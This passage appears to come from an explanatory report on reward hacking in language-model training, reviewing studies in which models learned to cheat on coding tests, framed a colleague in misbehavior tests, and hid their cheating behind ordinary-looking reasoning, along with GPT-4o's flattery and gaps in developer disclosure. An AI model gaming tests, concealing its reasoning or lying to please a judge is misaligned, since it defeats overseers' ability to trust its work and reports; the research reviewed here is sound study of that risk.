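Anthropic's study nearly reverses the fruit experiment by planting knowledge in the policy instead of an error in the judge. It is good evidence of what can happen after a model learns to cheat on such tasks, but not of how often a model would find the cheats unaided. The rewards also came from programs running tests, so the study isn't about preference training in the narrow sense.

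Golechha and colleagues reproduced the cheating more reliably than the wider misbehavior. All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the cheats, but when they learned about the cheats only from documents, both Olmo models cheated and both gpt-oss models did not. Harder programming problems made the cheating more consistent, which agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited their judges only on hard problems.

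Among the models trained on documents alone, the smaller Olmo had the highest average rate across the six tests for wider misbehavior, at 12.8%. Nearly 11 of those points came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. It had also drifted slightly toward misbehavior in a comparison run with the cheats disabled, so it isn't clear how much of the total came from cheating. In two of the other models, the documents alone increased misbehavior before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found in its own model. Some of the harm may therefore come from what models learn about cheating from the added documents, which is a further reason to be careful in applying the result to ordinary production runs.

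In the reproduction, the larger Olmo model also learned to conceal its cheating, though no penalty targeted its reasoning. When trained with a stronger drift penalty, it cheated while writing as if it were really solving the problem. Golechha and colleagues suspect that it had memorized the cheat. Another possible explanation is that the drift penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer. The starting model rarely reasons about cheating, so the trained model is penalized for doing so, while the reward depends on passing the tests and putting the reasoning in the right format, not on what the reasoning says. Ordinary-looking reasoning followed by a cheat would then earn the reward with the least penalty. If so, Google's policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning wouldn't by itself keep the reasoning honest.

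The planted results that come closest to predicting Anthropic's finding are those in which training on false answers led to misconduct on unrelated questions, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found with o3-mini. CHERRL would have missed such an effect because it measured the rewarded feature and the quality of the answers but not the policy's conduct elsewhere. Anthropic's finding also bears most directly on lying, since framing a colleague normally means knowingly blaming an innocent person. Even so, no judge would have rewarded the lie, which would be a side effect of learning to cheat on code.

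### What the published cases leave out

Developers can report only the failures they notice, and some are much easier to notice than others. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious within two days to OpenAI, which had 500 million weekly users. The goblins took longer to notice, and a safety researcher had to ask for them to be included in a check on verbal tics. A plausible falsehood on an obscure subject could go unnoticed indefinitely, especially if the people checking the answers share the raters' mistake. The scarcity of reports of production models learning to lie to please a judge is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

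The number of published cases also depends on what developers look for. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress, and a bad result wouldn't normally have stopped a release. The company then promised to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. That could lead it to find more failures, so a rise in published cases after 2025 needn't mean that training has become worse.

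These cases also don't show how often new reward signals cause trouble. OpenAI says that it is always experimenting with new signals and that each has its quirks, but its accounts of the flattery and the goblins don't say how many it has tried. If two out of 200 caused trouble, a new signal would be fairly safe, but if it was two out of ten, a new signal would be quite risky.

According to Redwood Research, the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account of the exposed reasoning is the scale of its reinforcement learning. The company treats that scale as a commercial secret. Production runs may be so large that even a tiny share of one involves more training than most published experiments on how reasoning becomes unreliable. Without knowing the scale, outsiders can't tell whether 1.5% of the attempts is a little training or a lot.

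Outside review can help. OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, and after the reviewer complained that crucial information was missing, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions. The reviewer found the account very reasonable if the information still undisclosed supports OpenAI, somewhat weaker if every claim made without evidence is ignored, and not convincing at all if OpenAI selected its evidence to persuade. OpenAI's accounts of the flattery and the goblins had no comparable published review, so readers have to choose among these approaches themselves.

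Even if the developers' reports are accurate, these cases can't be used to check the predicted size of a planted effect, because that requires knowing the reward gap between true and false answers, the rate of falsehood before training, and the optimization pressure. For GPT-4o, OpenAI published none of these, nor any estimate of how often its reward signals scored a flattering answer above a better one. Developers rarely disclose the error rates of the reward models they use in production. Public reward models are an uncertain substitute, since the ones Fein and colleagues audited differed even in the direction of their length bias.
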